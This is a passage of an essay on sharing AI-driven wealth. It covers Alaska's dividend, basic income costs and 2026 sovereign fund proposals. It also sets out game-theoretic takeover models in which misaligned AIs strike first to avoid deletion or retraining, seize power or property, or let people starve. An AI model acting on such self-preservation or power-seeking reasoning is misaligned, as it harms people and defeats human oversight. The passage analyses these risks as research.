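| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

Some of these totals include one-time help with energy costs, such as $298 in 2024 and $200 in 2026. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, notes that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. It was the same dollar amount as the first dividend, but prices had more than tripled in between. According to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The 2026 payment fits that pattern, although the extra $200 came from unexpectedly high oil prices.

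The fund itself did well. By February 2026 it held $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The 2025 dividends cost $685.3 million, less than 1 percent of the fund's value. The constitution kept politicians from spending the principal for fifty years, but only a statute protected the dividend.

The fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, and Alaska has no state income tax, so money withheld from dividends largely goes to services such as schools and health care. Voters may well prefer that, and it would be unfair to call the cut a theft. But the dividend should be one of the safest payments in American politics, because nearly every voter receives it, and a governor still halved it within a few weeks. Alaskans also had jobs, their state needed them, and a federal court had already overruled their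 legislature once. People in a fully automated economy might lack these protections.

A country could write both the fund and the dividend into its constitution. It would then lose the flexibility that Alaska's drafters wanted, and might have to keep paying dividends while it closed hospitals. Guaranteeing a percentage of the fund's value instead of a fixed dollar amount would partly solve this, because payments would fall automatically in bad years without breaking the guarantee.

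### The cost of $12,000 a year

Even Alaska's $3,284 was far too little to live on. Nayebi's *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses $12,000 a year for every American adult as a yardstick. Paying that to the roughly 267 million adults in the United States in 2024 would have cost $3.2 trillion, or 11 percent of the country's GDP of about $29.2 trillion. By comparison, American workers earned almost $12 trillion that year, according to Prospect.

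The $3.2 trillion is the gross cost. The amount transferred between people is smaller, because a worker whose taxes rise by $12,000 to pay for her own grant is no better or worse off. As wages disappear, that amount would move closer to $3.2 trillion, because most people would receive the grant and pay little towards it.

Growth makes a fixed grant cheaper. The following table keeps prices and the number of adults constant.

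| Size of the economy | Cost of $12,000 each, percent of GDP | Grant each, if it stays at 11 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2024 | 11 | $12,000 |
| Twice as large | 5.5 | $24,000 |
| Ten times as large | 1.1 | $120,000 |
| A hundred times as large | 0.11 | $1.2 million |

Reaching the third row would take about 116 years if GDP grew by 2 percent a year, and between 16 and 17 years if it grew by 15 percent.

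*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a fixed grant would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying it to total output or total capital. It also points out that an equal grant doesn't narrow the absolute gap between incomes. Only the tax that funds the grant can do that. Incomes of $10,000 and $1 million are $990,000 apart both before and after the grant, although a grant of about $12,000 would reduce the ratio between them from 100 to about 46.

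The choice between the two kinds of grant is partly political. Owners would have little reason to fight a fixed grant that came to 0.11 percent of GDP, so it might be the safer promise. Its recipients could buy plenty of anything robots can make, but they would fall steadily further behind in bidding for things robots can't make, such as a house by the sea or a politician's attention. A grant tied to GDP would let them keep up, but owners would have as much reason to abolish it each year as they had the year before.

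Nayebi asks how good AI would have to become before the income from it could pay for the $12,000 grant. In his model AI can do 42 percent of tasks and people do the rest, so this is well short of full automation. The productivity that AI needs on its own tasks is proportional to

(b / (Θ(1 − c)))^0.66

where b is the cost of the grant as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the public receives, and c is the share of that income lost to running costs. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 percent, roughly the effective rate of federal tax on company profits, and c at 60 percent. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as today's automation. If the public received 33 percent, the required figure would fall to 3.2.

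The formula gives the same result whether the public gets its third through taxes, shares or some other claim. The government would not need to nationalise the industry. Taking all of the income would lower the figure from 3.2 to about 1.6, so the first 18.5 percentage points of extra public income lower it more than the remaining 67 do.

These thresholds are uncertain. The first ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 across plausible running costs alone, and doubling the share of tasks that AI can do would halve it. Monopoly would also lower it, because there would be more profit to tax, though Nayebi warns that customers and governments would then depend on a few suppliers. The formula leaves out politics. The modeller chooses Θ, but an industry earning a large part of national income would have the motive and the money to keep it at 14.5 percent.

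### The plans of 2026

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would require every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned 50 percent of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the fund's shares. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

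In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America just over $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year, about a ninth of the cost of Nayebi's grant. A fund would need around $64 trillion to pay for the whole grant at that rate.

The bill has the same weakness as Alaska's dividend. The 5 percent is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Congress could also spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. Under another clause, no payout shall require the fund to sell its shares. If the fund kept them all, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive its $350 billion, and a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends.

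Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June thought the government should require AI companies to hand over half their stock. The bill cites industry support, including a proposal by Anthropic for a sovereign wealth fund, but Anthropic published that idea in a collection that it said did not necessarily represent its positions.

In April, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". Futurism objected that the plan would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Averaging over time helps with this. Alaska's formula averages over five years, but the Sanders bill uses the fund's average value over a single year,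 so if share prices halved and stayed there, the payout would halve almost at once.

By July, OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Other AI companies would give a similar stake, and citizens might receive shares through Trump accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent is worth about $125 per American. A 5 percent annual payout on that amount would be about $6 per person.

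The stake might affect regulation more than household budgets. Axios noted that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. This conflict of interest would be far larger with a 50 percent stake and a public that relied on the dividend, because every safety rule that lowered profits would also lower everyone's income.

*Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework* comes closest to universal basic capital. Anthropic (2026) recommends extending the new accounts to all working-age adults even if unemployment stays around 5 percent, because money invested early has longer to grow. The accounts can now hold only index funds. Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies, which would also create new demand for shares like its own.

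Starting early is sensible, but the sums would have to be much larger. An account that began with $1,000 at birth and earned 7 percent a year would hold about $3,400 at 18, enough to pay out $170 a year. Paying out $12,000 a year at the same rate would take a balance of $240,000. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, which would help in a temporary slump but leave many of them without capital if their jobs never came back.

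Anthropic names basic income and sovereign wealth funds as possible responses if unemployment passes its historical peaks, but says it is not yet ready to advocate either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved away from cash payments. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he said in May that fixed payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should own a stake, either through a public fund or as a share of computing power. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" and thinks nobody will need to save, but not saving would be sensible only for people who were certain the income would continue.

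Governments have done less. In May, California's governor ordered state agencies to explore "universal basic capital concepts", among many other policies for workers. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) announces studies and recommendations, but no accounts or payments.

On May 12, South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote on Facebook that the country should pay citizens a dividend from AI profits. The suggestion frightened investors. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reports that the main share index fell by as much as 5.1 percent, then recovered somewhat after he explained that he meant using unexpectedly high tax revenue. The president's office called the idea his personal view, according to Newsis' *Kim Yong-beom Calls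 for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). A single day's trading proves little, but it suggests that a government planning to collect AI profits should say exactly what it will take from the start.

### Cash or shares

Trammell and Ho compare the choice between cash and capital to the older argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. The case for cash is that people know their own circumstances, and the state needs a good reason to choose for them. Someone who worried that their basic income might end could use it to buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, while someone who trusted the government could spend it all.

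One possible reason is that people would save too little, since most have always lived on wages and expected the state to look after them in old age. Even careful savers would struggle to build up the protection that capital from the state would give them from the first day. A woman who saved a tenth of a $12,000 annual grant and earned 5 percent a year would have about $80,000 after thirty years, which would yield $4,000 a year. If the grant then stopped, she would lose three-quarters of her income.

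A citizen who is given a share could sell it immediately. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers, while factory managers and investors built up large holdings.

In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new regional and village corporations, which they couldn't sell for twenty years. It later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban keeps ownership spread out, but shareholders who think their corporation is badly run can't move their money elsewhere. Shares in a broad index fund would reduce the risk of being tied to one badly run corporation. People could also sign away a basic income by borrowing against years of future payments, and end up with nothing to live on. Trammell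 and Ho mention that governments could forbid this, as American law does for Social Security.

The better argument for limiting sales is that they can harm people other than the seller. Suppose Ann's shares are worth $10,000 to her and a billionaire offers $11,000. She gains $1,000 by selling. But if the sale gives him slightly more power over the government, and each of 100 million other citizens would pay a hundredth of a cent to prevent that, the sale does $10,000 of harm that Ann has no reason to consider. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protects people who don't own guns. The argument depends on how easily wealth turns into power, so it would be strongest in an economy where a fortune could buy an army of drones.

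Under dispersed ownership, small investors can't easily buy into private companies, and few would read the papers before a shareholder vote. A public fund could do both for everyone at lower cost. It would also better protect people from a company that tried to cheat its small shareholders, for example by issuing cheap new shares to insiders. But individual ownership looks safer against a government that wanted to stop paying. A finance minister can hold back a fund's dividend by leaving a line out of the budget, but would have to take people's property to stop the income from 267 million private accounts.

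A country could reasonably divide the capital between a public fund and individual citizens. It would need to be careful about who keeps the share register. If one government agency kept the records for all 267 million accounts, and automated police enforced whatever was recorded, a minister could cancel every citizen's holding with a single instruction. Using several independent custodians, some of them abroad, would make that harder.

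Switches would protect people even if the records were gone, because a citizen could stop her machine without asking a court. But one angry person could black out a city. Giving everyone an equal slice of the country's machines would limit the damage, because one person could then stop almost nothing, though ten million acting together could stop nearly 4 percent of production. A hacker who learned to trigger all the switches at once could still stop the whole economy, and the designers would have to make that impossible before anyone depended on the machines for food.

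## Trade with AIs that no government can overpower

A switch protects a citizen only if the machine cannot stop her from using it. Likewise, public funds, tax offices and share registers work only if someone can make AI systems, or their owners, obey the law. A few lawyers and economists have asked what would happen if AI systems had their own goals and no court could overrule them. Their hopeful answer is that such systems might still gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.

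### Why both sides would attack

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Under present law, an AI system is property, so a company can delete or retrain a misaligned system it owns, and the police will help if the system resists. A capable system would foresee this and have a reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat this standoff as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disable the other side permanently, because a weaker attack would invite retaliation.

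| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Whatever humans do, AIs therefore do better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because punishment can't make an AI that already expects to be deleted any worse off.

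One remedy is to ban companies from deleting AIs while letting them put AIs to work. Suppose the ban moves 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit them and they obey. AIs then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 from fighting, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 from leaving AIs alone. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans less than 2,999, so humans would rather leave AIs alone, and AIs would then attack. A more generous ban also takes more from humans, which gives AIs a reason to doubt that it will last.

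### Thousands of small bargains

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Humans and AIs could not rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack by either side would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce small, repeated sales, such as an AI selling a vaccine design for an hour of computing time and later selling another.

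Without enforceable contracts, even a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who already has the vaccine gains by not paying. With contracts, each side in Salib and Goldstein's example earns 3 from every sale. After 1,667 sales, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

This comparison makes peace look safer than it is. In the model, a player who attacks ends up with 5,000 in total no matter how long it has traded, as if it lost all its earlier earnings. An AI that kept its earnings could attack after the 1,667th sale and have about 10,000. Such an AI gains from attacking whenever the prize is worth more than all future trade. If it values each sale at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. An AI that makes one sale a day could therefore discount the future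 by almost 20 percent a year and still keep the peace, but one that makes a single sale a year could discount it by only 0.06 percent.

The trade must also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless on a certain date, each would plan to attack then and expect the other to do the same, so each would want to strike a little earlier.

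Fear can cause a war even when peaceful trade is worth more than war. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI does better by attacking once it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the three rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for humans to exploit. The offer would be more convincing then because humans would be giving up an advantage. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs, but they would deny AIs the rights to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves and to keep secrets, since any of these could suddenly change the balance of power.

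Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that an AI with savings has a stake in the law. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but a revolt could fail and would put its savings at risk.

Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, also thinks that property rights for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If AIs could keep their wages, companies would want to build only AIs willing to repay their training costs. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan objected that a company able to train such an AI could probably train it to do whatever else the company wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied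 that the first AIs might be easy to align but that later generations' goals might drift from their makers' aims. People would then need a legal system that protected them from those AIs.

### Finding the AI that broke the contract

Nobody can sue an AI without knowing which one it is, and that may be hard to determine. An AI system may make many copies of itself for a job, hire cheaper models from another company, and delete half of the copies within hours.

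In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. It would have its own money and computers, and its actions would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. A public registry would list what each AI could do for the company, such as spending up to $10,000 in a particular market until a particular date. Anyone dealing with the AI could check this within a second, as a shop checks a credit card.

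The certificate would link every action to a human owner and should also make the AIs easier to deter. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, because a disloyal one could spend the company's money on its own projects. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and computing power, leaving mainly companies that behave like a single agent and respond to fines. That is plausible in the long run, but courts would have to deal with the badly run companies in the meantime.

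Registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving van never chose to deal with the AI that drove it, and a money launderer may prefer a partner that cannot be traced. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check an AI's certificate, as banks must verify their customers' identities.

Property may not keep AIs peaceful if A-corps hold it. An AI has a stake in the law only if it has something to lose, but an A-corp belongs to its human owners, who might take the money out. More importantly, identifying an offender through a registry does not make it pay. A judge can freeze an A-corp's account only if the bank's computers, and whoever guards them, carry out the order.

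Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights make a difference only for moderately powerful AIs. Humans can control weak AIs without granting them rights. They write that "[w]e are dead either way," whether or not AIs have rights, if the first AIs considered for rights could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and had no use for human work.

### Sanctions, exits and a monopolist

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) is more optimistic about AI that no government can punish. Thompson models an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. The ASI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for people than the last.

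At first, a government can still punish theft, but it will do so only if people lose less from the punishment than from the theft. The ASI trades if it expects to be punished for stealing. Suppose people lose 50 from a theft and would lose 20 from punishing it. The threat is then credible, and the ASI pays for its zinc. If they would instead lose 80 from punishing it, the ASI knows it won't be punished, and steals. An ASI might also get away with many small thefts if people lose less from each one than they would from punishing it.

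Next, Thompson supposes that no punishment works, but that several ASIs each control a territory and people can move between them. The local ASI can take all the zinc at once, or it can "skim", taking little enough for people to stay. It skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, T is what it gets each year by skimming, s is what it gets each year after people have left, and δ is the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the ASI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds. The model assumes that a rival would take less than the thief people were fleeing. If the ASIs agreed to take the same amount everywhere, people would gain nothing by moving.

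In the third situation, one ASI rules everywhere and people cannot leave. The same inequality applies, this time because people who have lost everything expect to lose it again and so make less zinc. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson.

### Olson's ruler

In a 1993 article, Olson compared roving bandits with a bandit who settles down. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A bandit who controls a territory can collect from it every year, so he leaves people enough to make planting crops worthwhile. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed his subjects heavily but drove off roving bandits. Most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits.

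Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t, because they work less as the tax rises. A ruler who lives only on taxes collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent. Martin McGuire and Olson later considered a ruler who also earns part of the income in the market. If he receives a fraction m of everyone's after-tax income, his total is

100(1 − t)(t + m(1 − t))

His best tax rate is (1 − 2m)/(2(1 − m)), or zero if he earns at least half of market income.

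| Ruler's share of after-tax market income | Tax rate he picks | Output | Tax revenue | His market income | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A quarter | 33 percent | 67 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Half | Zero | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The ruler in the last row charges no tax because he already earns half the economy's income, and a tax would shrink the economy. He provides good conditions for business purely out of self-interest. Olson called such a stake an encompassing interest, and Thompson argues that a dominant ASI would have one too.

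The example works only if the ruler's own income falls when people work less. Suppose an ASI earns half of all income from robot factories that run just as well whether or not people work. Taxing people doesn't reduce the factories' output, so the ASI goes back to taxing 50 percent of what people produce. Full automation would therefore remove much of the ruler's reason to tax lightly, even if the ruler owned most of the economy.

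Refraining from theft is also a low standard. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to slavery. An ASI that owned people would give them food, medical care and schooling only to the extent that this raised their output.

The argument also depends on the ruler being patient. Thompson expects an ASI to be very patient because it doesn't age and can keep backups of itself. Some safety researchers hope an AI that cares only about the near future would be less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful but impatient AI would take everything immediately.

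An ASI that expected to live for a million years could still be impatient. If it could double its factories every year, as Trammell and Patel think possible, a tonne of zinc today would be worth two tonnes next year, and δ would be 0.5. That is below the two-thirds needed in the zinc example, so the ASI would take everything immediately and invest it. A fast-growing economy could therefore be more dangerous for people than a stagnant one, unless people's own output grew just as quickly.

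### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything. This could happen if there were many ASIs and none had a secure hold on its territory. Like the roving bandit, such an ASI has no reason to leave anything for next year.

People can respond by making only enough zinc for themselves. There is then little to steal, and an ASI that wants more has to pay before they make it. It does so if

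βE ≥ I

where E is the value of the zinc it can buy, I is what it gets by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β is the value of zinc delivered later relative to zinc delivered now. If E is 30 and I is 20, β must be at least two-thirds. People have a reason to deliver what they promised, because otherwise the ASI will take what little they have.

Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Producers there kept few goods that armed traders could steal, so the traders paid them in advance for goods to be delivered later.

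In the model, the ASI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An ASI that no government could resist could also hurt people who refused to work. Around 1900, agents of the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, wanted rubber that villagers had not yet collected. Instead of paying villagers enough to persuade them to collect it, the agents often held hostages until the village delivered its quota. Producers can safely withhold their work only from someone who cannot force them to do it, and Thompson assumes that the ASI is stronger than everyone else.

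### When people have nothing to sell

Unless people can punish theft, all of this depends on their producing something that the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply without them. Thompson defends this premise with comparative advantage, as do Salib and Goldstein. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500.

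Kulveit objected that an AI can copy itself, so its time is not scarce in the same way. Salib and Goldstein answer that every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are the bottleneck, an AI may prefer to hire people to repair its servers rather than use chips to steer a repair robot. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI can pay them in something it has plenty of, such as medicines it has invented.

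If electricity is the bottleneck, people compete with the AI for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI's best plan would then be to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think a very capable AI would be more likely to escape this shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion power. But such an AI could also build more chips, and once chips were cheap, the work people had been doing in place of chips would be cheap too.

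The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Covered in solar panels, that land would supply very roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten of today's most powerful AI chips. An AI would probably cover the deserts first, but if land became scarce and chips did not, a person would have to be more useful than about ten chips to justify using that land to grow their food.

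| What restrains the AI | If human output is negligible |
|---|---|
| Future trade | Each sale earns the AI almost nothing, so attacking pays better |
| Human punishment | The threat still works if people are strong enough to carry it out |
| Exit to a rival | The local AI loses nothing when people leave, and no rival gains by attracting them |
| A ruler's interest in output | There is almost nothing to tax |
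| Payment in advance | The AI has nothing to order, so it ignores people or takes the land and energy they use |

An ASI's patience would no longer protect people either if keeping them alive became a net loss. Suppose people pay the ASI 40 a year in tax and use electricity that would be worth 10 a year to it. It gains 30 a year by keeping them alive, but if the tax they can pay falls to 1, it loses 9 a year. A patient ASI gives more weight to future losses than an impatient one, so it has more reason to accept an immediate loss to get rid of people.

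Thompson is less worried about an AI that needs nothing from people, because it would have little reason to steal. It might still do great harm by accident, such as by polluting the air, and Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, as in Coase's theory. But people might have nothing the AI wanted, which would put them in a weaker position than the noisy factory's neighbour, who had too little to offer.

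Punishment is different because it needs no human output. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Even a system with only a 50% chance of destroying four-fifths of what AIs would gain from a one-sided attack would cut the attack's expected value from 5,000 to 3,000, no more than they would get from peace in the original game. It would be hard to build a system that a far more capable opponent could neither disable nor trigger by mistake, and to keep it working as AIs improved.

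### Would AIs fear being next?

Assadi's argument holds even if people produce nothing. He imagines them living entirely on rents and shares while AIs do all the work. He argues that AIs would leave this property alone because seizing it would make each AI wonder whether its own property would be taken next.

Assadi compares people in that economy to Alaskans. He estimates that private property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because no American's property would seem safe afterwards. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

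Both examples involve people who work. Russian peasants grew the grain that the Bolsheviks took, so they had good reason to grow less. A civil war caused much of the other damage. Filan's main objection in the interview was that AIs could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who don't, and robbing the idle owners would not discourage anyone from working.

Japan offers a closer comparison. After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The tenants kept farming the land, now as owners, and the economy grew unusually fast for the next two decades. A government can evidently take a great deal from people who live on rent without collapsing the economy.

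Assadi replied to Filan that AIs would become obsolete too. Suppose there are three generations of AI, and the oldest can still do some useful work. If the others establish a rule that owners lose their property once they are no longer useful, the oldest AIs can expect to be the next victims. They might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the newest AIs could then destroy the old ones and run copies of themselves on the old ones' computers, which gives the newest AIs a motive the other 49 states don't have. Assadi answered that the old AIs might wreck the computers first.

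This exchange weakens the argument but does not refute it. The argument is strongest if there are many kinds of AI, if each expects better models to replace it, and if none can simply upgrade itself. It would fail if the most capable AIs were confident that they would always be useful and could manage without the others.

### If AIs owned nearly everything

AI systems that saved more than people did would eventually own most of the world's capital. At that point they might agree to respect one another's property but not people's.

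The less people own, the less AIs would gain by taking it. Suppose ten AIs own 90 units of wealth each and people own 100 between them. If the AIs take the 100 and divide it equally, each gains 10 and then has 100 to lose. An AI comes out ahead on average only if the theft raises its own chance of later losing everything by less than 10 percentage points. If people own only 10 and the AIs own 99 each, each AI gains 1, and the limit falls to 1 percentage point. People might therefore be safer owning 1 percent of the economy than 10 percent, although they would have less influence over everything else.

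Assadi considers three arrangements that AIs might prefer to existing law. One would reserve property for a single superintelligence, which would have nobody else to reassure. His argument offers no protection in that case, but he thinks such a superintelligence could probably arise only from a sudden burst of AI systems improving their own software. In January 2026 he put the chance of this at 5 to 10 percent.

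Another arrangement would reserve property for AIs that are exceptionally good at acting together. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could rob everyone else without any risk of falling out afterwards. Assadi doubts that they could, because AIs would still have secrets and reasons to break promises, and would find it hard to verify one another's intentions. He adds that better organisation does not usually lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't steal from him. However, Amazon and the seller are subject to the same police and courts, which could punish Amazon for stealing.

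Finally, AIs could reserve property for themselves simply because they are AIs. Assadi thinks this would be an unlikely dividing line if many kinds of AI had spent decades working alongside people in the same companies. Conflicts would then be more likely to arise between mixed groups of AIs and people. He expects far more danger if a separate, very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted a human one. His example is Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century shared no legal system with the Aboriginal inhabitants and took all their land. He also argues that denying AIs any rights would make a united revolt more likely, because it would give them all the same grievance.

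The case for gradual integration is reasonable for the early decades, when most valuable contracts would involve people, but it becomes weaker later. If AIs owned 99 percent of everything, they would trade almost entirely with one another, and few of them would lose a customer or a colleague if people disappeared from the economy.

AIs could also take human property gradually. A sudden, total confiscation would create the strongest fear among other AIs that their property will be taken next. An annual charge of 2 percent on the property of owners who do no work would alarm far fewer AIs, but it would still halve people's holdings in about 34 years if those holdings did not otherwise grow.

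Arbel and colleagues consider a similar objection, that A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy. They reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that develop AI. People would own the A-corps, and governments could tax these companies and share out the money. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence. They would base the penalty on how much the offence helped an AI escape control, rather than on the harm done so far, which might be none.

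These rules are sensible, but people would have to adopt them before AIs own most of the economy. A fine deters an A-corp only if somebody can collect it. The tax office and the police would need computers and machines that took orders from the government, and would need them before the A-corps grew strong enough to refuse.

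## Markets governed by elected governments, kept and amended

Elected governments could adopt such rules through their existing institutions. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets under democratic government, the system of today's rich countries, would suit an economy run by advanced AI and even a civilisation spread over many planets.

Karl Marx saw wages under pressure and capital piling up in a few hands, and predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Wages are now far higher than in his day. Goldstein and Salib think Marx went wrong because he did not foresee how institutions would respond, for instance by building the welfare state. The comparison is useful but leaves out one difference, that the voters who demanded the welfare state also did the work the economy depended on.

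Goldstein and Salib examine the standard arguments for markets and democracy rather than trying to describe an ideal future. They work out what each argument depends on and ask whether AI, explosive growth or the settlement of space would change that.

| Argument for democracy | What it depends on | Goldstein and Salib's view of the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Many voters judge better than a few | Voters' judgements add information | Weaker |
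| Leaders provide public goods | Leaders need many supporters | No obvious change |
| The rich can commit to sharing | The vote is hard to take away | Hard to say, because the threat of revolt may rise or fall |
| Voters can remove bad rulers | Voters can tell that things are going badly | Probably stronger |
| People with different values can compromise | No group can simply impose its own values | Probably more important |

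The argument about voters' judgement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two options, and all judge independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. Goldstein and Salib expect the majority's advantage over a single voter to shrink as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. It could also shrink, for a worse reason, if voters rely on the same AI system. If all 1,001 follow its advice, the majority is right only as often as the system is.

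The case for democracy can grow stronger without giving rulers more reason to keep it. If a bad ruler could live and stay in power for a thousand years, being able to remove him would matter more to the public, but he would also lose more by leaving.

### How many supporters a leader needs

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a flood barrier or a scientific discovery. Goldstein and Salib explain why democracies provide such goods using selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone who helps choose the leader. The winning coalition is the group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but may be only a few generals and officials in a dictatorship.

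Suppose a leader of 1,000 people has 100 units to spend. She can build a flood barrier, which gives everyone a benefit of 1, or divide the money among the supporters she needs.

| Supporters needed | Gift to each | Benefit of the barrier to each | What the leader chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Gifts |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | Gifts |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 501 | 0.2 | 1 | The barrier |

A leader with ten supporters hands out gifts worth 100 in total instead of building a barrier worth 1,000. If she has 501 supporters, she builds the barrier, even if she doesn't care about the people it protects.

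The size of the selectorate matters because supporters compare what the leader gives them with what they could expect from a rival. Suppose a rival would also need ten supporters and would choose them at random from the 1,000. A supporter who deserts to him has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, so his gift of 10 units is worth only 0.1 on average. The leader can keep all ten loyal for slightly more than 1 unit in total and pocket nearly 99. If only 20 nobles were eligible, a deserter's chance would be one in two, and the leader would have to pay each of the ten more than 5.

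Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits real countries. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the statistical support disappeared once they controlled properly for other features of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita's team replied with new tests that they said supported the theory.

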